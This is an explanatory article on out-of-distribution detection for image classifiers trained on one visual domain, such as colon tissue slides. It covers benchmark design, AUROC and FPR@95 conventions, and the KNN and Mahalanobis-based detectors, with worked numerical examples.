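# Out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers trained on a single visual domain

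## What a detector must catch when all training images come from one domain

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each image to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of those classes, so that a person or another program can handle them. Most OOD research has used classifiers trained on varied everyday photographs, but many classifiers in practical use are trained on a single kind of image, such as stained tissue under a microscope, satellite tiles or chest X-rays. A detector for one of these classifiers has to catch both unknown classes that look much like the training images and images of a different kind altogether.

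### From image to label

A modern classifier is a neural network that works in two stages. A long stack of layers first turns the pixels into a feature vector, a list of numbers $z$. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the list has 2,048 entries. The final layer then computes one raw score per class, called a logit, by the rule $\ell = Wz + b$, where the matrix $W$ holds one row of learned weights for each class and $b$ holds one learned constant for each. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

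$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and the class with the largest $p_c$ becomes the prediction.

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so a six-class classifier divides all of its probability among those six for any image, with no option for "none of the above". Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, since only the differences between them affect the result. Logits of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the first class about 92%, and so do logits of −5, −9, −9, −9, −9 and −9. An image that fits every class badly can therefore get a confident label if it fits one class less badly than the rest.

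A classifier gives an image from outside its training distribution one of its known labels, sometimes with misleadingly high confidence. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace this problem to what they call the closed-set assumption, that test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

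An in-distribution (ID) image comes from the classes and the kind of image on which the classifier trained. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) defines an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its true class is not among the training classes. Under this definition, an odd appearance alone does not make an image OOD, so a slightly blurred picture of a known class does not qualify.

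### One domain or many

A visual domain is a setting that a group of images has in common, such as a sensor, a style or a subject matter. In a single-domain dataset, all classes share one domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, also requires that the features marking the domain carry no information about the class within the training set.

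Colon tissue slides form a single-domain dataset. Pathologists stain them all with the same two dyes, which turn the tissue purple and pink, so the colours the slides share don't help distinguish muscle from fat. In CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small photographs in ten classes, the background often differs by class, with airplanes against sky and ships on water. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, covers even more settings. Training on such multi-domain datasets rewards a network for registering the setting, because the setting helps predict the class, but training on a single-domain dataset does not.

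The formal definition in the 2025 paper uses a function that assigns each image a domain label. A dataset is single-domain if all its training images have the same label, and any image with a different label must then belong to an unknown class. In theory, a detector can therefore reject every image from another domain without rejecting any from a known class.

What a detector must catch depends on how someone defines the domain. Domains nest, as cats fall within mammals and mammals within animals, and Yang and colleagues note that members of a wider domain share fewer features. A colon slide belongs to the domain of colon tissue, but also to stained tissue in general and to medical images. A kidney slide is outside the first domain but inside the second, and we can't tell from the pixels alone which definition is right.

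The group's papers differ on one such case, a set of rock and mineral pictures that mixes close-ups, outcrops in the landscape and what appears to be a marble kitchen countertop. In the 2025 paper, the group questions whether this is a single-domain dataset. In 2026, Yang and colleagues count it as an unusually varied single-domain dataset.

### A colon classifier and three stray images

The example from here on is a set of 100,000 patches cut from stained slides of human colorectal tissue, each shrunk from 224 to 28 pixels a side. It is part of *MedMNIST v2*, a 2023 collection of small biomedical image sets. The patches fall into nine classes, which the 2025 paper *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* lists as adipose tissue (fat), background, debris, lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon mucosa, cancer-associated stroma (the connective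 tissue around a tumour) and colorectal cancer epithelium (the tumour cells themselves). "Tissue types" is a more accurate name for these classes than "colon disease", the paper's description, since fat, mucus and empty background are not diseases.

To produce unknown classes on demand, Yang and colleagues withhold a random third of a dataset's classes and train on the remainder, then repeat the whole procedure with five different draws. For the colon set that leaves six tissue types for training. Suppose that one draw withholds mucus, smooth muscle and cancer epithelium. The finished classifier then receives three images:

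- (a) a patch of cancer epithelium
- (b) a chest X-ray
- (c) a handwritten digit from MNIST, a classic set of scanned numerals

The epithelium patch, the X-ray and the digit are all OOD, and the classifier will assign each of them to one of its six tissue types. The epithelium patch is in-domain OOD, meaning that it belongs to an unknown class from the same visual domain as the training data. It has the same stain, magnification and general texture as the training images and differs only in the arrangement of its cells. The X-ray and the digit are out-of-domain OOD, or foreign images. The X-ray is closer to the training domain because it is also a medical image, and Yang and colleagues argue that images from such nearby domains are far more likely than digits to end up in a classifier's input.

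The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people notice them. If the classifier labels tumour cells as normal mucosa, the answer is plausible, and a reader who sees only the label has no reason to doubt it. Anyone who looks at a picture of a digit labelled as normal mucosa would notice the error, but in an automated pipeline there may be nobody checking the images.

Researchers have tended to test the two kinds separately, although a colon classifier in use could encounter either. According to Salehi and colleagues, open-set recognition studies usually withhold classes from one dataset, while OOD detection studies usually bring in images from a different dataset.

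### Adding a detector to a trained network

A post-hoc detector is a rule that computes an OOD score from an already trained network and flags any image whose score passes a threshold. The simplest rule uses one minus the largest softmax probability as the score. KNN and Mahalanobis detectors instead measure how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images, and ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the final layer computes the logits. These rules are popular partly because they leave the classifier's training unchanged. But if a digit and a patch of mucosa produce nearly identical feature vectors, no rule that works on those vectors can separate them, so detection depends heavily on how the network learned its features.

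Developers seldom train a classifier from scratch. In fine-tuning, they take a network already trained on a large, varied collection of images and continue training all of its weights on their own labelled images. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two of their colon classifiers in 2025, one from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and the other from a small version of Meta's DINOv2 network.

DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it learned without human labels. This kind of training can, for example, reward a network for giving matching features to two different crops of one picture. Developers can leave such a network frozen, using its feature vectors without training it on their own classes.

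Yang and colleagues' 2025 colon results allow a fairly direct comparison because they ran the KNN rule on both a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a frozen DINOv2. They measured the share of legitimate colon patches that the detector wrongly flagged with its threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD images. With ResNet-50, that share was 40.0% when the OOD images were withheld tissue, 12.4% when they were chest X-rays and 26.7% when they were handwritten digits. With DINOv2, it was 67.4% for withheld tissue, 0.1% for X-rays and 0.0% for digits.

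The networks differ in both architecture and training, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the gap. The pattern still makes sense, because frozen DINOv2 has never learned which differences between tissues matter but places digits far from colon slides in its feature space. The fine-tuned network is better at detecting unknown tissue and much worse at detecting images from other domains. It also had more trouble with digits than with X-rays, though a person would expect the opposite.

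### How foreign images reach a working system

The 2025 paper offers scenarios such as a pathology classifier receiving chest X-rays because of mislabelled data, but cites no instance of that happening. The best documented cases of misrouting come from radiology and are less extreme.

In November and December 2020, Moscow's radiology network automatically sent 5,373 chest studies, for research purposes only, to Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program for detecting ten kinds of abnormality in frontal chest X-rays. Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, later excluded 621 of those studies (11.6%) because they showed the chest from the side, a rotated patient or a different part of the body. They print one of the side views that the program had analysed as though it were frontal.

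The paper attributes the problem to human error in the image files' tags. The program used these tags to pick its input, so a wrong tag could give it the wrong view or anatomy. However, the paper doesn't break down the 621 images by type, and a rotated frontal X-ray is still a frontal X-ray, so few of them may be truly foreign.

*A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* (Ibragimov, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2023) describes a second system in the same registered trial, run on a month-long live stream of X-rays from 178 Moscow centres. The organisers expected some non-chest images and counted it as an error if a program issued a report on one. Ibragimov and colleagues therefore put a separate network in front of their diagnostic one, trained to sort inputs into frontal chest X-rays, side views and everything else, and added a step that located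 the lungs and caught cropped images. Their system rejected 173 of the 17,888 images it processed, about 1%, as not frontal, corrupted or cropped.

That is far below 11.6%, though the two figures count different things, since the description of the second system's checks doesn't mention patient rotation. The checks also wrongly rejected at least one proper chest X-ray, which the paper shows. For unusable input, roughly 1% seems a more sensible guide than 11.6%, and the rate for images from another domain is presumably lower still.

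File tags are unreliable outside Moscow too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the series description, a text field in the standard medical image file, named a projection for only 12,580 of 22,274 X-rays. Relying on the field would have mislabeled a side view as frontal in 364 of those 12,580 (2.9%). One CT examination produces several series of images, and *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* reports that software largely relies on incomplete or ambiguous tags to choose which series goes to which model.

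In pathology, unfamiliar images can come from contaminated slides, and this is the case closest to the colon classifier. Tissue from one patient sometimes ends up on another patient's slide through a poorly cleaned tool or a shared water bath. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies that found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with 0.4% of the contaminants posing a high risk of misdiagnosis. A laboratory that makes a million slides a year would therefore produce up to 30,000 contaminated slides, of which up to 120 would be dangerous. Pathologists train to spot stray tissue and disregard it.

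The four models that Irmakci and colleagues built had no such training. The team digitally added patches of foreign tissue to slides that the models had not trained on, and every model got worse with at least one contaminant. In the most extreme case, the team selected bladder patches to which a prostate cancer detector gave unusually heavy weight. Adding 0.033 square millimetres of that tissue to needle biopsies produced a false positive rate of 97%. Because the patches were selected this way, the result shows how badly a contaminant can mislead a model but is weak evidence of how often accidental contamination would. The models also judged whole slides of placenta and prostate, rather than single patches of colon. Whether the bladder tissue counts as out-of-distribution depends on how the domain is defined, since it falls outside a domain of prostate slides but within one of stained tissue.

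Changed sensors are the other commonly cited source of OOD images. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on past screening images from five British services. The system recommended recalling 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for an older Hologic model. Kelly and colleagues treat this as a distribution shift, and it matters to the women screened. But the newer machine's images are not OOD by the label-based definition, because each still shows either cancer or no cancer, and the system can output both labels. A detector that flagged every such image would reject images from patients the system is meant to screen.

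## How to build the test and read its scores

A fair test specifies in advance which images the detector should flag. Researchers agree that the detector should flag images from unknown classes, but they disagree about how it should treat a change in appearance. The mammograms from the newer Hologic machine show why this disagreement matters.

### New content or new style

One view is that a detector should react only to new content. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, define content as the factors that matter for the task and style as those that don't. They argue that a self-driving car crossing a continent should keep driving past unfamiliar houses but hand control to the driver at a type of intersection it has never seen. A medical detector should likewise flag an unusual cell structure and ignore artifacts from the equipment.

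One test of the Stylist method uses satellite pictures of buildings, with the type of building as content and the location as style. The detector learns from certain building types in Europe, America, Asia and Africa. It then has to pick out new building types in Australia without flagging familiar types just because the location is new. Stylist takes feature vectors from a pretrained network, measures how much each feature's distribution shifts between the training regions, and discards the features that shift most. This raised AUROC by up to 8 percentage points, but the largest gain took one detector from 41.9% to 49.9%, which is no better than chance (50%).

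Full-spectrum OOD detection applies the same principle to larger collections. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark with shared code, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) add altered pictures of known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet test. Some pictures are corrupted, for example by blur, and others show the object in a different artistic style. A detector that flags any of them as OOD has made a mistake. All the current methods they tested had serious trouble with this version of the test.

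Yang and colleagues, by contrast, want the detector to catch every image from a foreign domain. Under both views, the detector should reject a handwritten digit sent to the colon classifier, because a digit is new in both content and style. The views can conflict when a colon slide comes from another laboratory and is stained a slightly different shade. Fat on that slide is still fat, so the detector should accept it under both Smeu and colleagues' principle and the label-based definition of OOD. But the formal definition of a single-domain dataset assumes that any image from another domain has an unknown class. This assumption holds if the domain is "stained colon tissue", but not if it is "colon tissue stained in this laboratory".

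The sensible choice is to define the domain broadly enough that every image outside it belongs to an unknown class. Images from outside the domain then count as OOD, and known tissue with an unfamiliar stain counts as ID. A complete test would include both. Domain Bench, the set of tests that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Domain Feature Collapse*, takes its ID test images from the same dataset as its training images, so it would not lower the score of a detector that rejected every slide from a new laboratory.

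Stylist can't be assumed to work for single-domain classifiers either. It requires several training environments to identify which features reflect style, and a single-domain dataset may have only one. It might also discard the features that distinguish a digit from a slide.

### Withholding classes

In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) made withholding classes into a protocol, adjacent OOD detection, to expose detectors whose training ignores class labels. They withheld a random 25% of the classes in datasets of faces, cars and food, and ran each experiment with three random seeds, which determine the classes withheld. *Domain Feature Collapse* increased these to a third of the classes and five seeds.

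For the colon classifier, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw three of the nine tissue types at random and set all their images aside.
2. Divide the images of the other six types into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train the classifier on the six types, and keep the version of its weights that classifies the validation images most accurately.
4. Compute OOD scores for the ID test images, the withheld tissue and each set of foreign images.
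5. Repeat with the next seed, and average the results over all five.

Every network in the comparison gets the same five draws. This matters because the choice of withheld classes affects the difficulty. Empty background, for example, is presumably easier to tell from the other classes than one kind of connective tissue is. Five draws cover only a small part of the 84 ways to choose three tissue types from nine, and Yang and colleagues report noticeable variation between seeds. With only five seeds, the one-sided signed-rank test they use also cannot give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03, even if one detector beats another in every draw.

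In their 2026 experiments, Yang and colleagues withheld roughly a third of the classes: two of seven rock types (29%) and three of eight kidney tissue types (37.5%).

Open-set recognition studies already split datasets by withholding classes, but Zhang and colleagues object that this makes the problem smaller and less like real use. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they prefer to take unknown classes from CIFAR-100, since both datasets come from the same larger collection of images. Their objection is fair when a related dataset from the same source exists. Colon slides may have no such dataset, and then withholding classes is the practical option.

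The protocol is also demanding because the withheld images can resemble the training images in every respect except class. In the faces dataset, the same face may appear with a known expression and with a withheld one, so a detector can't succeed by detecting an unfamiliar person. Yang and colleagues argue that almost any real system could receive such inputs, since a collection of disease images made today cannot include a disease that first appears next year. They also prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class, though the theorem doesn't quantify that chance.

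### The datasets and the foreign images

Domain Bench applies this protocol to eleven datasets.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Butterfly | Butterfly species | 75 | 2,786 |
| Cards | Playing cards | 53 | 7,624 |
| Colon | Stained colorectal tissue | 9 | 89,996 |
| EuroSAT | Land use seen from a satellite | 10 | 27,000 |
| Fashion | Clothing, in greyscale | 10 | 70,000 |
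| Food | Dishes | 101 | 101,000 |
| Garbage | Waste, sorted by material | 9 | over 4,000 |
| Plant | Healthy and diseased leaves | 38 | over 50,000 |
| Rock | Rocks and minerals | 7 | over 2,000 |
| Tissue | Kidney cortex under a microscope | 8 | over 200,000 |
| Yoga | People in yoga poses | 6 | 2,964 |

Some of these datasets fit the idea of a single domain better than others. For their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues dropped Butterfly, Cards and Plant and sorted the other eight into two groups. Colon, Tissue, EuroSAT and Fashion each come from one kind of sensor or image format. Food, Rock, Yoga and Garbage each have a narrow subject, but the settings of their photographs can vary widely. The yoga pictures, for example, come from the web and may show one person in a studio and another on a beach. A result on colon slides is therefore clearer evidence about single-domain training than a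 result on yoga poses.

Each classifier also faces the same pool of eight foreign sets:

- MNIST, the handwritten digits
- SVHN, house numbers photographed from the street
- Textures, close-ups of surface patterns
- Places365, photographs of scenes
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small photographs of objects and animals
- Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes
- chest X-rays from the MedMNIST collection

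The first seven sets come from OpenOOD. DINOv2 was trained on such a wide variety of pictures that they may have included images like those in the other sets. Yang and colleagues added the X-rays to answer this possible objection to using DINOv2 as a detector.

Standard benchmarks sort foreign sets into "near" and "far" OOD. When the training set is CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, because they also show particular objects, and count digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too diverse to sort by meaning, they call a set near if it is hard to detect. Neither grouping helps much with the colon classifier. A CIFAR-100 photograph of an apple and an MNIST digit both come from a foreign domain, so good scores on near and far OOD would not show how well a detector recognizes unknown tissue. The labels can also mislead, because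 the 2026 experiments put the withheld classes in the slot that OpenOOD's software labels "near".

A foreign set can also contain known classes by accident. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 Places365 pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. A food classifier needs its own exclusions, since both Tiny ImageNet and the food dataset have a class for pizza. If the classifier was trained on pizza, a detector that correctly accepts a Tiny ImageNet pizza picture would be scored as wrong.

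### AUROC and FPR@95

OpenOOD compares the ID test images with one OOD set at a time and averages the results within each group of OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues report three measures. The two central papers use two of them, AUROC and FPR@95.

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

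It needs no threshold. A perfect detector gets 100%, and one that assigns scores at random gets 50%.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positives. Its meaning depends on whether ID or OOD images count as positive, and both conventions are in use. In the following example, a detector has scored 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, and a higher score means the detector considers an image more likely to be OOD.

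| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

If OOD is the positive class, the detector has to flag 19 of the 20 OOD images. Flagging every score of 4 or more achieves this but also flags the ten ID images that scored 5 or 7, so FPR@95 is 10/20, or 50%.

If ID is the positive class, the detector has to accept 19 of the 20 ID images. It can do so by flagging only scores of 6 or more, which lets through the two OOD images that scored 2 and 4. FPR@95 is now 2/20, or 10%.

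Both calculations use the same detector and scores. The 50% reflects the few OOD images that look most familiar, and the 10% reflects the one ID image that looks strangest. AUROC does not depend on the convention. The OOD image has the higher score in 356 of the 400 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so AUROC is 89%.

According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class. Yang and colleagues state the same convention in their 2026 paper. Their 2025 figures presumably follow it too, because they come from OpenOOD's evaluator. The Python library detectors does the opposite, labeling ID images 1 and OOD images 0. FPR@95 figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same convention.

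Under the OOD-positive convention, the score is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch nearly all the images in a particular OOD set. That threshold changes from one set to the next, but a working detector usually has only one. The hospital running the colon classifier couldn't set its threshold this way, because it would not know in advance what stray images to expect. It does have plenty of ordinary colon slides, so it could choose a threshold that accepts 95% of those. The ID-positive score is the share of a given kind of OOD image that gets through at that threshold.

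Random scoring gives an FPR@95 of 95% under either convention, so an FPR@95 in the high eighties is poor even when the AUROC looks respectable. On the withheld facial expressions, the softmax baseline that Yang and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 70.8% and an FPR@95 of 88.2%.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD images are. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 patches sent to the colon classifier show unknown tissue, and that the detector has the 40% FPR@95 that KNN achieved with the fine-tuned ResNet-50. At that threshold, it would catch 95 of the unknown patches but also flag 3,960 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so only about one in 43 flagged patches would show unknown tissue.

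### Choices that can distort the results

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the number of neighbours that KNN uses. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies chose these settings using the test images, which made the results too optimistic. For CIFAR classifiers, OpenOOD instead sets aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear in the OOD test sets. It tries several settings on these and on some ID validation images, then keeps the setting with the highest AUROC.

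Yang and colleagues also tuned their detectors on validation images from Tiny ImageNet, one of their eight foreign test sets. If they kept OpenOOD's split, they used no test images for tuning, but they still chose the settings on the same kind of image that they later tested on. This probably favours detecting foreign photographs over detecting unknown tissue, since none of the OOD validation images shows tissue. The advantage can't have been decisive for every method, because ReAct on the colon classifier still had an FPR@95 of 72.3% on Tiny ImageNet. A cleaner design would tune on a foreign set outside the test pool, and perhaps on one tissue type withheld from both training and testing.

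Image size also complicates the comparison between networks. In the 2025 experiments, ResNet-50 received images 64 pixels wide, while DINOv2 received images 224 pixels wide, with about twelve times as many pixels. The colon patches are originally 28 pixels wide, so enlarging them adds no detail for either network, but a food photograph loses much of its detail at 64 pixels. The two fine-tuned networks also differed in optimiser and length of training, which makes any gap between them even harder to explain.

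Resizing can also make foreign images easy to detect. An MNIST digit is 28 pixels wide and a CIFAR picture 32, so at 224 pixels both look blurred next to a food photograph that began at a higher resolution. A detector could separate them by blur alone, regardless of what they show. Zhang and colleagues left two older sets of resized pictures out of OpenOOD because obvious artifacts made detection trivial.

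The 2026 paper lists different sizes: 28 pixels for Fashion, 64 for Colon, Tissue and EuroSAT, and 224 for the other four datasets. The two papers' ResNet-50 results on food therefore appear to come from images of very different sharpness. Yang and colleagues also describe the colon images as greyscale, although the stains are purple and pink. This is probably an error in the text, but if they discarded the colour, they removed one of the easiest ways to recognise an out-of-distribution image.

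Averages can hide large differences between foreign sets. The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives an FPR@95 of 53% for models trained on medical images and tested on MNIST. In the detailed results, however, 53.0% is the softmax rule's average over all eight foreign sets on the colon classifier, and the figure for MNIST alone is 38.2%. The rule catches nearly all chest X-rays, with an FPR@95 of 3.3%, but does slightly worse than random scoring on Textures, at 96.1%.

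The average also depends on which sets are in the pool. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which all contain small pictures of everyday things, make up three-eighths of the out-of-domain score. Chest X-rays make up only one-eighth, although a pathology classifier is more likely to receive an X-ray by mistake than an everyday photograph. Averages over the training datasets also depend on which ones are included. Yang and colleagues' 2025 summary leaves out Rock as an outlier and covers the other ten datasets, while the 2026 averages cover eight, including Rock.

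## How KNN, Mahalanobis distance and ReAct compute their scores

KNN, Mahalanobis distance and ReAct compute their scores from a trained classifier's feature vector $z$. In the formulas below, a higher score $S$ means that an image is more likely to be OOD, although several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

Those papers also compute FPR@95 with ID images as the positive class, so it measures the share of OOD images that are mistaken for ID. "Miss rate" is a clearer name.

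### Two baselines that need only the logits

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the usual name for the simplest rule, one minus the largest class probability. The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the logits, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_j p_j \qquad\qquad S_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}$$

The logarithm of the sum, called the log-sum-exp, lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\log C$. The energy score is therefore close to the negative of the largest logit. Unlike softmax, it depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, one logit of 5 and five of 1 give an energy score of −5.09, while one of −5 and five of −9 give 4.91, although both sets have the same MSP score.

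Neither baseline requires tuning or noticeably slows prediction. Both fail on an unfamiliar image that produces one very large logit.

### KNN

The KNN detector compares a new image with stored features of the training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe the following procedure:

1. Run every training image through the network once, divide its feature vector by its length, and store the result.
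2. Do the same with the new image to get $\hat z$.
3. Measure the distance from $\hat z$ to each stored vector and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest distance as the score.

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert_2} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{KNN}} = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector. The procedure does not use the class labels. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so KNN compares only the directions of feature vectors. ResNet-50's features are never negative, so the angle is at most 90 degrees and the score is at most about 1.41.

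Dividing feature vectors by their length can change which image looks more familiar. Suppose two training images have features (6, 0) and (0, 6), an ID test image has (12, 1), and an OOD image has (2, 2). Without the division, the OOD image is 4.47 from its nearest training image and the ID image is 6.08 from its nearest, so the OOD image looks more familiar. After the division, the distances are 0.77 for the OOD image and 0.08 for the ID image, so the ID image correctly looks more familiar. On an ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues found that dividing by length lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. They attribute the gain to ID images having longer feature vectors than OOD images, which spreads the ID images far apart before the division.

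KNN's main setting is $k$. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 on validation images and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A larger $k$ stops a few odd training images from making an OOD image look ID. But if $k$ exceeds the number of images in a class, the $k$-th neighbour of an ordinary ID image must come from another class. The Butterfly dataset has about 37 images per species, so even the CIFAR-10 setting of 50 would reach other species.

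KNN needs more storage than the other detectors. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The colon classifier would need about half a gigabyte at most. In Sun and colleagues' tests, searching the full ImageNet store raised the time per image from 7.0 to 10.3 milliseconds. Using a random 1% of the training images and reducing $k$ to 10 eliminated the extra time and barely changed the miss rate.

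KNN assumes that ID images have close neighbours and OOD images don't. Sun and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions about how the features are distributed, which is true in the sense that it doesn't require each class to follow a particular distribution. Their theorem shows that a KNN threshold can reproduce the decisions of an estimated optimal classifier. It makes the assumption about neighbours explicit by modelling OOD features as equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of ID features, so it doesn't cover an image of a digit whose features land among those of mucosa. KNN can also raise false alarms on rare but legitimate images, because they have few close neighbours.

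### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction in feature space alike. Mahalanobis distance measures each departure relative to how much the training images vary in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into an OOD detector. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_j$ of each class $j$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how features vary, separately and together, around their class means:

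$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j} z_i \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}(z_i-\mu_j)(z_i-\mu_j)^\top$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = \min_j\, (z-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_j)$$

For example, a single class might have mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second, and no correlation between them. The point (2, 0) is a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, and the point (0, 1) is a distance of 1. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $1^2/0.01 = 100$. The detector scores the second point as much more anomalous, even though it is closer to the mean, because it is ten standard deviations away.

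This sensitivity to small variances is the method's strength, but it also means that a small change to the variances can change the score a lot. Adding 0.1 to each variance lowers the score of (2, 0) only from 1 to 0.98, but lowers the score of (0, 1) from 100 to about 9. Such additions are common because $\Sigma$ has an inverse only if the training features vary in every direction. With 2,048 features, that requires more than 2,048 training images. After a third of the classes are removed, Butterfly and Yoga have on average fewer than 2,000 images left, even before some are set aside for validation and testing. A Mahalanobis detector for a ResNet-50 trained on those sets therefore needs an adjusted covariance matrix, and the adjustment can change which out-of-distribution images it detects.

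Lee and colleagues justify using Mahalanobis distance by relating Gaussian features to softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They infer that a softmax classifier's features might be Gaussian, but this doesn't have to be true, because other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities. Their better evidence is that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the softmax classifier.

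The original detector did more than apply this formula to the final features. It processed each image as follows:

1. At each of several layers, average the layer's output over all positions in the image to get one feature vector.
2. Find the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance at that layer.
3. Change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the image closer to that class.
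4. Recompute the distance for the altered image.
5. Add up the distances from all layers, each multiplied by a weight that a small additional classifier has learned.

Most of the Mahalanobis method's originally reported performance came from two extra steps, altering the image's pixels and using several layers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN house numbers, Lee and colleagues reported a miss rate of 67.5% for MSP and 45.5% for Mahalanobis distance on the final features alone. Altering the pixels reduced the Mahalanobis miss rate to 7.7%, using several layers instead reduced it to 8.6%, and doing both reduced it to 3.6%.

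But Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and $\varepsilon$ using validation images that included 1,000 from the same OOD dataset as the test images. They also tuned the detector without real OOD images, using images altered to fool the classifier instead. Most results remained fairly good, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the miss rate on SVHN rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that the best layer weights varied even between two OOD sets for the same ImageNet classifier. Researchers now mostly use the simpler version, with the final features and unaltered images. From here on, "Mahalanobis distance" means that version.

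The simple version stores one mean per class and a matrix of about 4.2 million numbers, or 17 megabytes, for ResNet-50. It should work well when each class forms a single cluster and the clusters have roughly the same shape. It will probably fail on an OOD image that differs from the training images only in directions where they vary widely. In the example above, the point (4, 0) scores 4, no more than the point (0, 0.2).

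### Relative Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++

Researchers have proposed two simple corrections, each for a different weakness. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren, Fort and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), is meant for unknown classes that resemble the known ones. It fits one additional Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to that from the distance to each class:

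$$S_{\text{rel}} = \min_j \left[ (z-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_j) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0) \right]$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. Ren and colleagues arrived at this score by splitting the ordinary Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, ID and OOD images differed clearly in the 120 directions where the training features varied most. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their combined contribution hid the difference. Subtracting the distance computed with $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ removed most of this noise and raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

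The same subtraction could make the detector miss an image from outside the domain. Suppose the second feature in the earlier example measures something all classes share, such as the colour of the stain. Each class then has the same mean and variance along that feature as the whole training set. The point (0, 1) is 100 from both its class and the overall distribution along that feature, so the difference is zero. Relative Mahalanobis distance is therefore a poor choice if the features that mark the domain carry no information about the class. Yang and colleagues define a single-domain dataset as one with this property.

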